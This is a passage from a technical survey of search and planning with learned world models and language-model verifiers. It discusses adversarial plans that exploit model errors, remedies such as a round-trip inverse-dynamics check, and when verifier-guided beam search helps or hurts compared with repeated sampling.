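Tian and colleagues measured the effect by executing 50 candidates from the same iteration and calculating their true cost, the same distance measured on the image the simulator actually reaches. At iteration 10, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. At iteration 20, only 44% did, so by then the planner was choosing candidates mostly based on the model's errors.

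### Counting the plans that a search gives up

On Wall, the share of plans that succeeded fell from 56% after 11 iterations of the search to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. With LeWorldModel, success fell less over 30 iterations, from 68% to 64% on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, and from 80% to 77% on TwoRoom, a navigation task like Wall.

These averages understate the loss, because a search can solve new problems while it loses old ones. Tian and colleagues therefore execute the plan after every iteration, always from the same starting state. They count the problems that at least one of these plans solves, and define the adversarial rate as the share of those problems that the final plan fails. On Wall, the search found a working plan for 122 of the 148 problems (82%) at some iteration, but the final plan failed 64 of those 122, an adversarial rate of 52%. No single iteration solved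 more than 56% of the problems.

The test covered 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. Some used MPPI (model predictive path integral control), which averages candidate action sequences and gives more weight to those with better scores. Seven combinations failed on between 14% and 68% of the problems they had previously solved, and the other six failed on at most 8%.

A low rate of lost solutions is weak evidence that the score steers the planner, because a plan that ends close to the edge of the goal area can succeed on one iteration and fail on the next. The test also needs 30 executions per problem from an identical start, which is easy in a simulator but slow on a real robot. Tian and colleagues suggest trying it on about 50 problems first. If the planner solves 40 of them at some point, a measured rate of 10% has a standard error of about 5 points. A pilot of that size will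 detect a planner that loses half its solutions, but it can't reliably distinguish a rate of 8% from 14%.

### Why the predictions don't reveal a bad plan

An adversarial plan is one that the world model predicts will reach the goal but that fails when the agent executes it. The obvious defence is to score each prediction for signs that something is odd. Tian and colleagues tested such warning scores on problems the planner had already solved once, where each later plan either still worked or had become adversarial. They measured each score by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a random failing plan as more suspicious than a random working one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score.

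| Warning score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance from the last predicted state to the nearest training example | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Best score based on the size of the planned actions | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The predicted cost can't separate the two kinds of plan because the planner has already minimised it for both. Novelty scores do little better, because a predicted end state at the goal looks like an ordinary picture of the goal. On Cube, 95% of adversarial plans had a predicted end state as close to the training data as a real image would be, and on Wall all but one did.

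*Search or Scoring?* found a similar contrast on Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks. The distance to the goal separated successes from failures well when it was computed from the image the robot actually reached, with an AUROC of 0.94. Errors in the predicted image made the same distance nearly useless, with an AUROC of 0.54.

### Wrong labels in the Wall data

Tian and colleagues traced the failures on Wall to the training data. Each example contains an image and a stored position for the agent. For each unit of action, the agent moves two units in the images but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both rates, so it predicts only half the actual change in position, and the planner exploits this error by choosing actions that are too large.

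The model's validation loss was normal because the validation data contained the same mistake. When Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on positions corrected with the simulator, success after 30 iterations rose from 39% to 82% and the adversarial rate fell from 52% to 5%. Fine-tuning on positions read from the images gave 85% success. On 50 problems, the same fine-tuning reached 42% success with the original labels and 84% with corrected ones, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the improvement.

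A builder who finds a high adversarial rate should replay some of the training data and compare the recorded positions, actions and images before adding anything to the planner.

### The round-trip check

A planner has not only a predicted image but also the actions that are supposed to produce it. The round-trip check of Tian and colleagues uses an inverse-dynamics model, a small network that estimates the action taken between two consecutive states. They train it on real states, then apply it to the states the world model predicts for a plan. If the estimated actions differ from the planned ones, the planner penalizes the plan.

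*ACID* (Seo, Kim and Kwak, 2026) had already added a penalty of this type to the planning cost and reported better planning across four world models and six tasks. Its method infers individual actions from the predicted states. This is a problem when the world model predicts only one state for every five actions, because many different five-action sequences lead to the same state.

Suppose an agent moves along a line with the actions 3, 1, 1, 0 and 0. It ends up 5 units away, just as it would with five actions of 1. A network given only the start and end states can't tell these two blocks of actions apart, so at best it returns an average of the blocks that fit. If that average is 1 for each action, the squared mismatch with the agent's plan is 4 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 6, even though the plan and the prediction lead to the same place. Comparing the sums of the actions instead gives a mismatch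 of 0, because both are 5.

In general, the squared error of such a network splits into two parts:

$$\lVert \tilde g - a \rVert^2 = \tfrac{1}{k}\lVert s(\tilde g) - s(a)\rVert^2 + \lVert \tilde g^{\perp} - a^{\perp}\rVert^2$$

Here a is the planned block of k actions, g̃ is the network's estimate, s adds up a block, and ⊥ marks what remains after subtracting the block's mean from each action. If the next state depends only on the sum, no network, however large, can learn the second part. On TwoRoom, a network trained to estimate sums explained 96% of their variance on validation data, while one trained to estimate single actions did no better than always guessing the mean.

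The round-trip check keeps only the first part. For a plan of H blocks, the mismatch and the new cost are

$$r(a) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\lVert g(\hat z_t, \hat z_{t+1}) - s(a_t)\rVert^2, \qquad \tilde c(a) = \hat c(a) + \beta\,\frac{\sigma(\hat c)}{\sigma(r)}\,r(a)$$

where ẑ_t is a predicted state, g is the small network and ĉ is the predicted cost. The standard deviations σ are taken over the candidates in the current iteration, so with β = 1 the cost and the penalty vary by the same amount. The builder has to choose β, and Tian and colleagues did so with about 50 separate problems per task.

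The penalty has to outweigh an adversarial plan's advantage in predicted cost, but it doesn't have to identify every adversarial plan. Suppose an adversarial plan has a predicted cost of 1 and a mismatch of 5, while a working plan has a predicted cost of 3 and a mismatch of 0.5. If the penalty equals the mismatch, the totals are 6 and 3.5, so the planner chooses the working plan. If the penalty is 0.25 times the mismatch, the totals are 2.25 and 3.125, so the planner chooses the adversarial plan.

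The table gives the percentage of problems solved by the final plan, without replanning. CEM is the cross-entropy method, and JEPA-WM is a third published world model. In PushT, the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position.

| World model and task | Planner | Adversarial rate | Success without the check | Success with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 68% | 24% | 55% |
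| DINO-WM, Wall | CEM | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| LeWorldModel, Reacher | CEM | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWorldModel, Cube | MPPI | 17% | 62% | 72% |
| LeWorldModel, Cube | CEM | 16% | 64% | 79% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | CEM | 14% | 71% | 75% |
| LeWorldModel, PushT | CEM | 8% | 82% | 81% |
| LeWorldModel, TwoRoom | CEM | 7% | 77% | 81% |
| LeWorldModel, TwoRoom | MPPI | 7% | 86% | 80% |
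| JEPA-WM, PushT | CEM | 6% | 67% | 52% |
| DINO-WM, PushT | CEM | 0% | 92% | 88% |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze | CEM | 0% | 100% | 92% |

The check raised the success rate of all seven planners whose rate was 14% or more, and five of these gains were statistically significant. The gain on Reacher was small, probably because its actions are torques on an arm's joints, and their effects on the arm don't simply add up.

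With the penalty, success fell for five of the six planners with low adversarial rates. The largest drop was with JEPA-WM on PushT, where the reported counts imply that the planner solved about 35 of 67 problems instead of 45. When a search rarely ends in an adversarial plan, a penalty has few bad plans to remove but can still lower the ranking of good ones. Builders should therefore measure the adversarial rate before adding a penalty, and leave the penalty out if the rate is low.

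### Comparing the remedies

The check's network trains in 4.5 minutes for Wall and 15 for Cube, and adds only 0.2% to 3.1% to planning time. Tian and colleagues compared the check with simpler remedies, again without replanning.

| Change to the planner or model | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 64% | 77% |
| Twice as many iterations | 28% | 64% | 75% |
| Three times as many candidates | 45% | 59% | 76% |
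| Clipping actions to the range in the training data | 52% | 61% | 70% |
| Early stopping | 56% | 68% | 77% |
| Penalty when an ensemble of five models disagrees | 61% | not reported | not reported |
| Penalty on single actions, as in *ACID* | 64% | 71% | 78% |
| Round-trip check | 76% | 79% | 81% |
| Model fine-tuned on corrected labels | 82% | not applicable | not applicable |

Clipping helps on Wall, where adversarial plans use unusually large actions. On Cube, only 3% of the actions were out of range, and the adversarial rate stayed at 16% after clipping because the planner had combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicts. On TwoRoom, clipping cut the adversarial rate from 7% to 1% but also cut success from 77% to 70%. The adversarial rate can fall because the planner finds fewer working plans, so the builder also has to check the success rate.

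Early stopping needs no new network and saves computation, but it applies one stopping point to every problem. On Wall, the planner finds some working plans before iteration 11 and others later.

An ensemble penalises plans for which its models' predictions differ, so it misses errors that the models share. On Wall, the ensemble consisted of the released model and four retrained predictors. If all of them learned from the wrong positions, they would tend to make the same mistake.

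The difference between the check (76%) and the corrected labels (82%) was not statistically significant. Correcting the labels is still the better repair when the builder can find the fault, because it removes the error and leaves the planner unchanged. The check is useful when the fault is unknown.

### What replanning hides

Most benchmarks let the agent replan during an attempt. With replanning, the ordinary planner solves 88% of the Wall problems, and the check raises this only to 89%. A reader who saw only these figures would conclude that the planner was sound.

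The 88% success rate is high because of two features of the benchmark. The released protocol stops each search after 10 iterations, just before the plans begin to get worse. The agent also gets a second try, and a problem counts as solved if either plan works. The first plan alone solves 54% of problems, or 66% with the check. A second try is of little use when the first failure can't be undone, such as when a robot drops a cup.

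On Cube, replanning didn't hide the problem, and the check raised success from 70% to 81%. On Wall, the penalty on single actions lowered success with replanning from 88% to 76%.

Replanning can make matters worse. In *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) point out that many planners start each search from the previous solution. Such a planner keeps optimising the same sequence of actions at every step, which amounts to a much longer search. A builder should therefore report success both for a single search at the full budget and with replanning.

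### Penalising unfamiliar plans

Seven years before Tian and colleagues measured adversarial rates, Boney and colleagues described planning as an agent's attack on its own model. In one of their examples, a planner controlled three valves in a simulated chemical reactor. The model predicted that the plan would reach the production target, but in the simulation the plan exceeded the pressure limit.

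Their remedy is a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to remove random noise from the agent's past experience. The planner maximises the predicted reward G minus a penalty, so higher is better here:

$$G - \alpha \sum_{\tau}\lVert g(x_\tau) - x_\tau\rVert^2$$

where x_τ is a short stretch of the planned states and actions, g(x_τ) is the network's cleaned-up version, and α sets the strength of the penalty. If a stretch resembles past experience, the network changes it very little. If it is unfamiliar, the network moves it towards something more familiar, and the penalty grows. In theory, the best possible denoiser moves each point in the direction in which the data become denser, by an amount proportional to the slope of the log-density. The slope can also be zero at a sparse point between two clusters of data, so a small penalty doesn't guarantee that a plan is familiar.

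They tested the penalty on a simulated two-legged runner called Half-cheetah, using models trained for 300 episodes. These models were already ensembles.

| Planner | Average return without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy method | 10,955 | 12,967 |
| Gradient-based planner | failed completely | 12,796 |

The gradient-based planner calculates how a small change in each action would affect the predicted reward, then adjusts all the actions to increase that reward. It optimises more efficiently than random sampling, so it starts exploiting the model's errors sooner. The penalty clearly improved this planner's results. The gain for the cross-entropy method is less certain because the standard deviations were around 3,000. On an easier task, balancing a pole on a cart, the penalty made no noticeable difference because the planner hadn't been exploiting the model's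 errors.

The penalty also discourages the agent from trying anything new. When Boney and colleagues used it from the start of training, the agent learned to run within a few episodes but stopped improving after about ten, and never performed as well as the unpenalised method eventually did. This drawback matters less for a finished planner than for one still collecting data.

### Retraining the world model

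A builder can also change the model so that it contains fewer errors that a planner can exploit. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to do this.

The first method runs the planner's own action sequences in a simulator and adds the real outcomes to the training data. The second method, which needs no simulator, takes a recorded state and action, finds the small change to them that most increases the model's prediction error, and trains the model to predict the original outcome from the changed state and action. The table shows success with replanning.

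| Task | Gradient-based, original model | Retrained on simulated outcomes | Retrained on perturbed data | Cross-entropy method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| PushT | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |

The first method, training on simulated outcomes, helped on only one of the three tasks, although it seems the more natural repair. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the predicted cost. Training on perturbed data made the cost change more smoothly with the actions and removed many local minima, while training on simulated outcomes hardly changed its shape. This suggests that the original planner failed partly because it got stuck in local minima, as well as because the predicted cost misled it. With the model retrained on perturbed data, the gradient-based planner matched or beat the cross-entropy method in about a tenth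 of the time. The perturbations have to be small, since training with large ones can make planning worse.

Agrawal and colleagues also describe the cross-entropy method as fairly robust to model errors, because they found almost no gap between its predicted and true costs on PointMaze. Tian and colleagues likewise found an adversarial rate of 0% on that task. The result doesn't hold on Wall or Cube, so builders should run the test on their own task.

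*Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) describes another way to repair world models through training. Its maps of predicted and real costs show that the original models favour plans with poor outcomes, while the retrained models favour plans that end closer to the goal. The maps are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

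### Starting from demonstrations

*Search or Scoring?* appears to reach the opposite diagnosis of Wall. Of 25 failures there, 19 were search failures, because a scripted route through the door had a lower predicted cost than any candidate in the planner's last iteration.

Both findings can be true, because the planner may replace a working plan with a failing one that has a lower predicted cost. A third plan, a clean route through the door, would still have a lower cost than either. The planner needs a better starting point for its search, since the results for more iterations and more candidates show that a longer search of the same kind does not solve the problem.

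One way to repair a planner is to retrieve recorded demonstrations in which the robot starts and ends in positions similar to those in the new task, and include their actions among the first candidates. This worked best on PushT and Wall. On Metaworld, where the model's predictions were unreliable, it was better to choose actions without the model. Executing the average of the 30 most similar demonstrations solved 127 of 168 new tasks, while using the model to choose among demonstrations solved at most 87. Both methods require demonstrations of similar movements.

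### Goals beyond the planner's horizon

Even a planner with perfect predictions can fail if the goal is farther away than it looks ahead. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) tested a planner that looked five steps ahead. At points in expert demonstrations on Metaworld, it compared the expert's next actions with 100 random sequences. The expert's actions reliably ranked in the top 10% only if the target was at most five to ten steps away, depending on the network that encoded the images. The full tasks take 16 to 53 steps. Making the predictor 81 times larger didn't extend the range.

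They then replaced the world model with the simulator and measured the true distance to the target. With a five-step lookahead, success was 92% for targets five steps away and 41% for targets twenty steps away. The success rate with the learned model was 40% at twenty steps, so almost none of the failure came from prediction errors. The round-trip check can't help here because the actions and the predicted states agree.

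The trouble is the distance score. A robot may have to move its gripper away from the target to get a proper hold on an object, and a short plan that does this looks worse than one that moves straight ahead. Alrasheed and colleagues tested several remedies on complete tasks with the learned model:

| Planner | Success |
|---|---|
| Looks 5 steps ahead, never sees the real outcome | 23% |
| Looks 5 steps ahead, replans after every step | 30% |
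| Looks 30 steps ahead, replans, same computation | 47% |
| Looks 30 steps ahead, replans, six times the computation | 52% |
| Looks 5 steps ahead, replans, has a subgoal 5 steps away | 76% |

Subgoals helped most, but they came from an expert's solution to the same problem, which an agent won't have when the problem is new. A longer lookahead helped more than replanning, and any builder can use one.

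Singh discusses a similar decline on TwoRoom, where LeWorldModel reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but 26% of goals 100 steps away. Of three versions of the model, the one with the least accurate predictions was best at reaching distant goals. A builder should therefore plot success against the distance to the goal before trying to improve the predictions.

### Overestimated values at the end of a short plan

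Some planners look only a few steps ahead and use a value function to estimate everything after that. TD-MPC2, a widely used planner of this type, ranks action sequences by

$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h r_h + \gamma^H V(z_H)$$

where r_h is the predicted reward at step h, V is the estimated value of the last predicted state z_H, and γ is the discount factor. Higher is better here. If V is too high for some states, the planner will favour plans that end in them.

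Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, compared TD-MPC2's value estimates with the returns that its learned policy actually earned over 100 episodes.

| Task | Numbers the agent sets at each step | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| One-legged robot, standing | 4 | 15% |
| Dog, trotting | 36 | 231% |
| Humanoid, slide task | 61 | 746% |
| Humanoid, running | 61 | 2,159% |

They blame a mismatch between the policy and the planner. TD-MPC2 trains a policy that picks actions directly and a value function that estimates how well that policy would do. But the planner collects the training data, and it usually picks better actions than the policy. If the value function overrates an action that the policy would take and the planner wouldn't, the agent never tries that action, so it collects no data that would correct the error. The error then spreads to other states through the training targets.

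Looking ahead by itself gives little protection against value errors. In Lin and colleagues' analysis, planning H steps ahead cuts the effect of these errors to at most γ^(H−1) times what it is when choosing one step at a time, where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.99 and H is 3, the guaranteed reduction is only about 2%.

They fix this by adding a term to the policy's training that rewards it for choosing actions the planner has taken. The value function then mostly has to judge actions that appear in the data. The change needs fewer than ten lines of code and no extra computation. It more than doubled the average return on a set of humanoid movement tasks and slightly improved the average on seven other tasks with dogs and humanoids. In a test on two tasks, a policy that simply copied the planner did almost as well. *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (2025) builds on that idea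 by training the policy to imitate the planner and learning the values of that policy.

Removing the planner from training can make value estimates less accurate, so it is a poor fix. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports that a version of TD-MPC2 trained without planning badly underestimated the value of good actions and gave nearly the same estimate for every episode, apparently because it had never seen high returns. Training with the planner partly corrected this. A builder can check for both overestimates and underestimates by running the policy from a sample of states and comparing the returns with the value estimates.

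## Testing verifiers that guide a language model's search

A language model that searches for a solution step by step needs a score for unfinished solutions, just as a planner with a short lookahead does. A verifier supplies this score, and in this section a higher score is better. A wrong score can do more harm here than in best-of-n, because the search may discard a sound solution before the model finishes it.

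### Two ways to rate an unfinished solution

Step-level beam search keeps only the best-rated partial solutions at each step, where a step is usually a line or paragraph of reasoning. Yu and colleagues trained both common kinds of verifier for this search. For the outcome-supervised value model, the language model wrote 50 or 100 solutions to each training problem, and a program labelled each solution by whether its final answer was right. The value model learned from these labels to predict whether a partial solution would lead to a right answer. They trained the process-supervised reward model on a public dataset that labels the correctness of each step.

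The two can disagree about steps that are correct but make no progress. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* that a model may restate the problem or list its constraints without finding a way to solve it.

### Guided search against repeated sampling

Yu and colleagues tested two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, on school word problems from GSM8K and competition problems from MATH. They compared guided search with repeated sampling at equal numbers of finished solutions and measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution.

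On GSM8K, search guided by the process-supervised model beat repeated sampling by more than 20 percentage points with one finished solution, but repeated sampling had overtaken it by 16 solutions. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook search guided by the outcome-supervised model at only 4 solutions. The table shows how far guided search trailed at 32 solutions.

| Verifier | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
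| Outcome-supervised | about 10 points | about 20 points |
| Process-supervised | about 5 points | nearly 30 points |

The comparison favored guided search in one way, because the model wrote eight candidates for each path at every step. The search therefore generated roughly eight times as many steps for the same number of finished solutions.

With enough samples, independent sampling can overtake a search guided by a verifier. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. A single sample is then correct 11% of the time. A search that writes eight candidates per step will almost always have a correct one to choose from. If the verifier picks a correct candidate 95% of the time at each step, the search succeeds 60% of the time. But eight independent samples also have a 60% chance of including a correct solution, and 32 have a 97% chance. Keeping more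 partial solutions at each step (a wider beam) helps only if they contain different mistakes. When the verifier overrates a particular mistake, partial solutions that share it can fill the beam.

Guided search trailed most on hard and unfamiliar problems. With DeepSeekMath, the outcome-supervised model and 32 solutions, it trailed by 3 points on the easiest of MATH's five levels and by 24 on the hardest. The gap on the hardest level was 33 points when Yu and colleagues left that level out of the training data. The gap may be smaller on easier levels partly because both methods solve most easy problems, which leaves less room for a difference.

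### Generation failures and selection failures

To find out why searches failed, Yu and colleagues checked every candidate partial solution in searches that generated 64 candidates per step and kept 8. They had the model complete each candidate 4 times on GSM8K or 16 times on MATH, and counted it as valid if any completion reached the right answer. A failed search is a generation failure if the model wrote no valid candidate at some step. It is a selection failure if the model wrote valid candidates but the search kept none of them.

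Here is an example with 8 candidates, of which the search keeps 2.

| Candidate | Verifier's score | Correct completions out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.42 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0 |

The search keeps candidates 1 and 2 and discards both valid ones, 3 and 6, so this is a selection failure. The builder needs a better verifier or a wider beam. If the last column contained only zeros, it would be a generation failure, and the builder would need a better model or more candidates.

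In searches guided by the outcome-supervised model, selection failures accounted for 77% to 89% of all failures. They were most common where few candidates were valid. Generating more candidates while still keeping eight didn't improve coverage and sometimes lowered it.

These percentages depend on what counts as valid. With 64 candidates and 16 completions each, the test makes 1,024 attempts at a single step. If every candidate were unsound but each completion had a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching the right answer, at least one candidate would look valid 64% of the time. The test would then wrongly count discarding that candidate as a verifier error. The test can also miss sound candidates. If the model completes a sound candidate correctly only 5% of the time, all 16 attempts would fail 44% of the time. A builder can repeat the count with a stricter rule, such as requiring at least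 two correct completions, to see whether the diagnosis changes.

### Relying less on the verifier

Yu and colleagues tried two ways to reduce selection failures. The first draws candidates by the same rule as soft best-of-n, with a temperature setting that makes the choice more random as it rises. In the example, always keeping the top two never keeps a valid candidate. Drawing two at a temperature of 0.1 keeps at least one valid candidate 49% of the time, compared with 46% for drawing two purely at random.

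In the other method, the model completes each candidate once and the same verifier rates the finished solution. The search can use this rating alone or average it with the candidate's original score. The table shows how many percentage points each method added to the share of choices that kept at least one valid candidate. The last two columns cover MATH levels that Yu and colleagues left out of training.

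| Method | GSM8K | MATH | Level 4, unfamiliar | Level 5, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw, temperature 0.1 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 8.7 | 5.3 |
| Random draw, temperature 10 | 1.6 | 6.1 | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| Rating of one completion, used alone | 1.8 | 1.7 | 6.0 | 2.5 |

The scores estimate a probability, so they lie roughly between 0 and 1. At a temperature of 10, this makes the best-rated candidate only about 1.1 times as likely to be drawn as the worst. This almost random choice kept a valid candidate more often than choosing by the verifier's ranking did.

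This doesn't show that a search should choose at random. The measure scores keeping one valid candidate the same as keeping eight, and Yu and colleagues measured the gain at each choice, not in complete searches. Completing every candidate also takes a lot of compute, because the model has to write 64 full solutions at each step.

### Results with newer models

Later studies mostly measure whether the one answer a system returns is correct. They show when guided search improves or worsens that answer, but they don't measure coverage enough to settle whether repeated sampling still overtakes guided search on it.

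*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its process reward model on 23 sets of mathematics problems. Best-of-8 answered 72.7% correctly, the best beam search 71.9% and Monte Carlo tree search 71.2%. The differences weren't statistically significant, but the tree searches generated much more text. At least one of eight independent solutions was correct for 79.8% of problems, so the reward model sometimes failed to pick out a correct solution even when scoring complete ones.

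The verifier was also less reliable early in a solution. Near the end, its scores correlated at about 0.5 with the correctness of the final answer, compared with about 0.37 ten steps earlier. A builder can plot this correlation by step for another verifier before using it to prune early steps.

Greedy best-first search answered only 46% correctly and finished fewer solutions than the other methods. Its guarantee of finding a solution helps little when the number of possible texts is practically unlimited and the budget is small.

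Fadeeva and colleagues compared the two kinds of score using a newer verifier with 7 billion parameters. A model with 1.5 billion parameters generated the solutions, and each beam search kept five paths and generated five continuations of each. The verifier's training data came from MATH, not from the other four sets. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | MATH | Olympiad-Bench | Science-QA | Common-senseQA | Logic puzzles |
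|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 70.6 | 33.6 | 56.0 | 35.1 | 44.2 |
| 25 samples, weighted vote | 80.5 | 43.6 | 67.0 | 49.8 | 56.2 |
| Beam search on step correctness | 77.4 | 38.5 | 44.8 | 31.1 | 38.0 |
| Beam search on predicted success | 80.1 | 43.8 | 64.8 | 49.9 | 55.0 |
| Their own method | 81.1 | 45.0 | 70.3 | 54.5 | 64.5 |

Beam search guided by step correctness did worse than a single sample on the last three sets. Much of the loss came from picking the top-rated of the five finished solutions. Taking a majority vote among them instead raised beam search's average over the five sets from 46.0% to 57.0%.

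Their own method writes five solutions separately. At each step, the model proposes a continuation, and the program accepts it with probability

$$(V \cdot Q)^{\alpha}$$

where V is the estimated probability that the step is correct, Q is the predicted chance of eventual success, and α sets how strongly to trust them (10 in the table). After five rejections, the program draws one of the five proposals, favouring high scores. The solutions never compete for places, so an overrated path can't push out the others, and a majority vote decides the answer.

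As the search budget grew in one test, beam search remained competitive on MATH but got worse on OlympiadBench and ScienceQA. With step correctness as the score, the decline began at a beam width of about five on OlympiadBench and three on ScienceQA. These widths are rough estimates because each test used only 100 problems. Larger budgets therefore still harm search with newer verifiers, at least on unfamiliar problems.

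Dalal and colleagues offer a formula for the largest number of candidates at which search should still help:

$$\hat n = 1 + e^{\Delta^2/2\sigma^2}$$

Here Δ is the difference in true quality between a correct and an incorrect candidate, and σ is the standard deviation of the verifier's errors. The limit is about 8 if Δ is twice σ, and about 91 if Δ is three times σ. The formula gives a cautious lower limit because it assumes that only one candidate is correct, no matter how many the model writes. If the share of correct candidates stayed the same, independent errors alone wouldn't cause a decline, as with the optimizer's curse.

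### When guided search helps

Guided search can help most on long solutions. If a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, only about one independent sample in a million is correct. A beam search needs the right step to be among its candidates each time, which is far more likely.

*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proves that when a search ranks partial solutions by the model's own probabilities, the number of samples needed depends mainly on the hardest single step. Earlier guarantees for best-of-n depend on the product of the difficulties of all the steps. The proof requires the correct partial solution to have a higher average log-probability than every alternative of the same length, at every length. The paper also constructs a case where this condition fails and beam search that keeps only one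 partial solution discards the correct path at least 75% of the time, however many samples it draws.

Several experiments do find an advantage for verifier-guided search. In *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026), beam search answered 51.8% of MATH problems correctly with 64 verifier calls, compared with 42.4% for best-of-64 and 44.6% for majority voting. How the verifier is trained also matters. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that its verifier outperformed an outcome-supervised one most clearly when the search wrote more continuations of each path. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) tested open-ended tasks, with a language model rating partial answers against a rubric. Larger search budgets always helped, but one model still did worse on science questions than when it answered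 directly.

A search can also limit the harm from bad ratings by waiting longer before it discards candidates and discarding fewer at a time. *Thought-Level Beam Search for Reasoning* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) does this with models that write very long solutions. The program runs 256 solutions at once and lets each reach 12,000 tokens before copying it. At each check, it replaces the 16 lowest-rated solutions with new branches from the 16 highest-rated. A sound solution is therefore discarded only if it ranks in the bottom sixteenth, whereas Yu and colleagues' search discarded seven-eighths of its candidates at every step.

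This method beat a majority vote among 256 independent solutions in all 15 comparisons, which covered three models of 4 to 14 billion parameters and five sets of problems. It also used 20% to 69% fewer tokens. Most accuracy gains were between one and three points, and the largest was 14. Because the method combines its answers by a weighted vote, the experiment doesn't show whether its coverage was also higher.

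### Scoring the gain from each step

Language models tend to overrate their own work. In *Spend Less, Reason Better*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this error by having the model rate only what the latest step added. Their agent answers questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and a step is usually a search for information. If n is the state before the step and n′ the state after it, the new value is

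$$V(n') = \Phi\big(V(n) + \Delta\big)$$

where Δ is the model's estimate of the gain and Φ keeps the value within a fixed range. A search that finds nothing new should get a gain of zero or less, even if the agent already has most of the facts it needs. The agent then tries something different. If the gain is positive, it continues from the new state, and once the value passes a threshold, it writes an answer.

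The agent picks the next state to extend at random, with probability proportional to V^(1/r), where V is the state's value and r is the fraction of the budget left. Given two states with values of 0.8 and 0.4, the agent picks the higher-valued one 67% of the time with the full budget and 94% of the time with a quarter left. It therefore explores early and concentrates on its best path later.

Li and colleagues compared this method with a majority vote among independent attempts. The table shows the average percentage of exactly correct answers on four sets of questions.

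| Model | Voting, 5 searches | Voting, 20 searches | Tree search, 5 searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 19.4 | 33.4 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 28.9 | 29.3 | 38.6 |

Five searches allow few complete attempts at such questions, so voting has few answers to choose from. In a test with GPT-OSS-20B and ten searches, voting scored 26.8%. A tree search that chose states at random scored 21.5%. Adding the step values raised this to 30.9%, and also adding the budget rule raised it to 38.8%. The test had no version that rated whole states, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from scoring each step's gain instead.

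Adding up gains also adds up their errors, so a model that overrates every step by 0.05 will overrate a ten-step path by 0.5, unless the value reaches its upper limit first. Li and colleagues prove that the search will very probably reach an answer if the budget is large enough and there is a path on which every step has at least a fixed positive gain. They don't prove that the answer will be correct.

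### What an exact checker can and can't do

Lean checks every finished proof, so a prover that uses it can't return a wrong proof, however high that proof scored. The survey by Wei and colleagues recommends tree search mainly for problems where a program can reliably check the finished answer. But such a check also helps repeated sampling, which then succeeds whenever at least one sample is correct. Yu and colleagues' comparison therefore matters most for these problems.

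Lean can also reject an invalid step immediately, and the prover in *NanoProof* (2026) discards such steps as soon as the model writes them. But a valid step can still lead to a dead end. For example, if the goal is to prove that 9 is divisible by 2 or by 3, Lean allows the prover to choose the first option, which leaves the goal of proving that 9 is divisible by 2. Lean will never accept a proof of that, but it doesn't report that the goal is impossible.

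Theorem provers need a score to decide which partial proof to extend. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) notes that most earlier systems use a hand-written heuristic or a learned value. *NanoProof* predicts how many levels of the proof remain, as AlphaProof does, and *Aristotle* (2025) uses the same model to propose steps and estimate their value. Errors in these scores can waste computation or leave a theorem unproved, but they can't make an invalid proof pass verification.

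Choosing which failed proof to repair is a similar problem, because Lean rejects all of them. *Compile to Compress* (Li, Tian and Wang, 2026) trains a value function on pairs of attempts to make this choice. The function learns to rank later attempts on a successful path above earlier ones, and a fresh start above attempts that never led to a proof. The program then picks an attempt at random, favouring those with high values, so it never rules one out completely.

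The program in *VERITAS* (Acharya, Liao and colleagues, 2026) first samples five complete proofs of each theorem and searches only if all five fail. When Lean rejects a proof, the program keeps the steps before the error as a new starting point, and a language model estimates the chance of finishing from there. The table shows how many of 244 competition-level theorems each method proved. All the methods started from the same five samples.

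| Method | Claude Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Five samples only | 175 | 149 |
| More proof sketches, without Lean's feedback | 177 | 153 |
| One step at a time, with backtracking | 209 | 193 |
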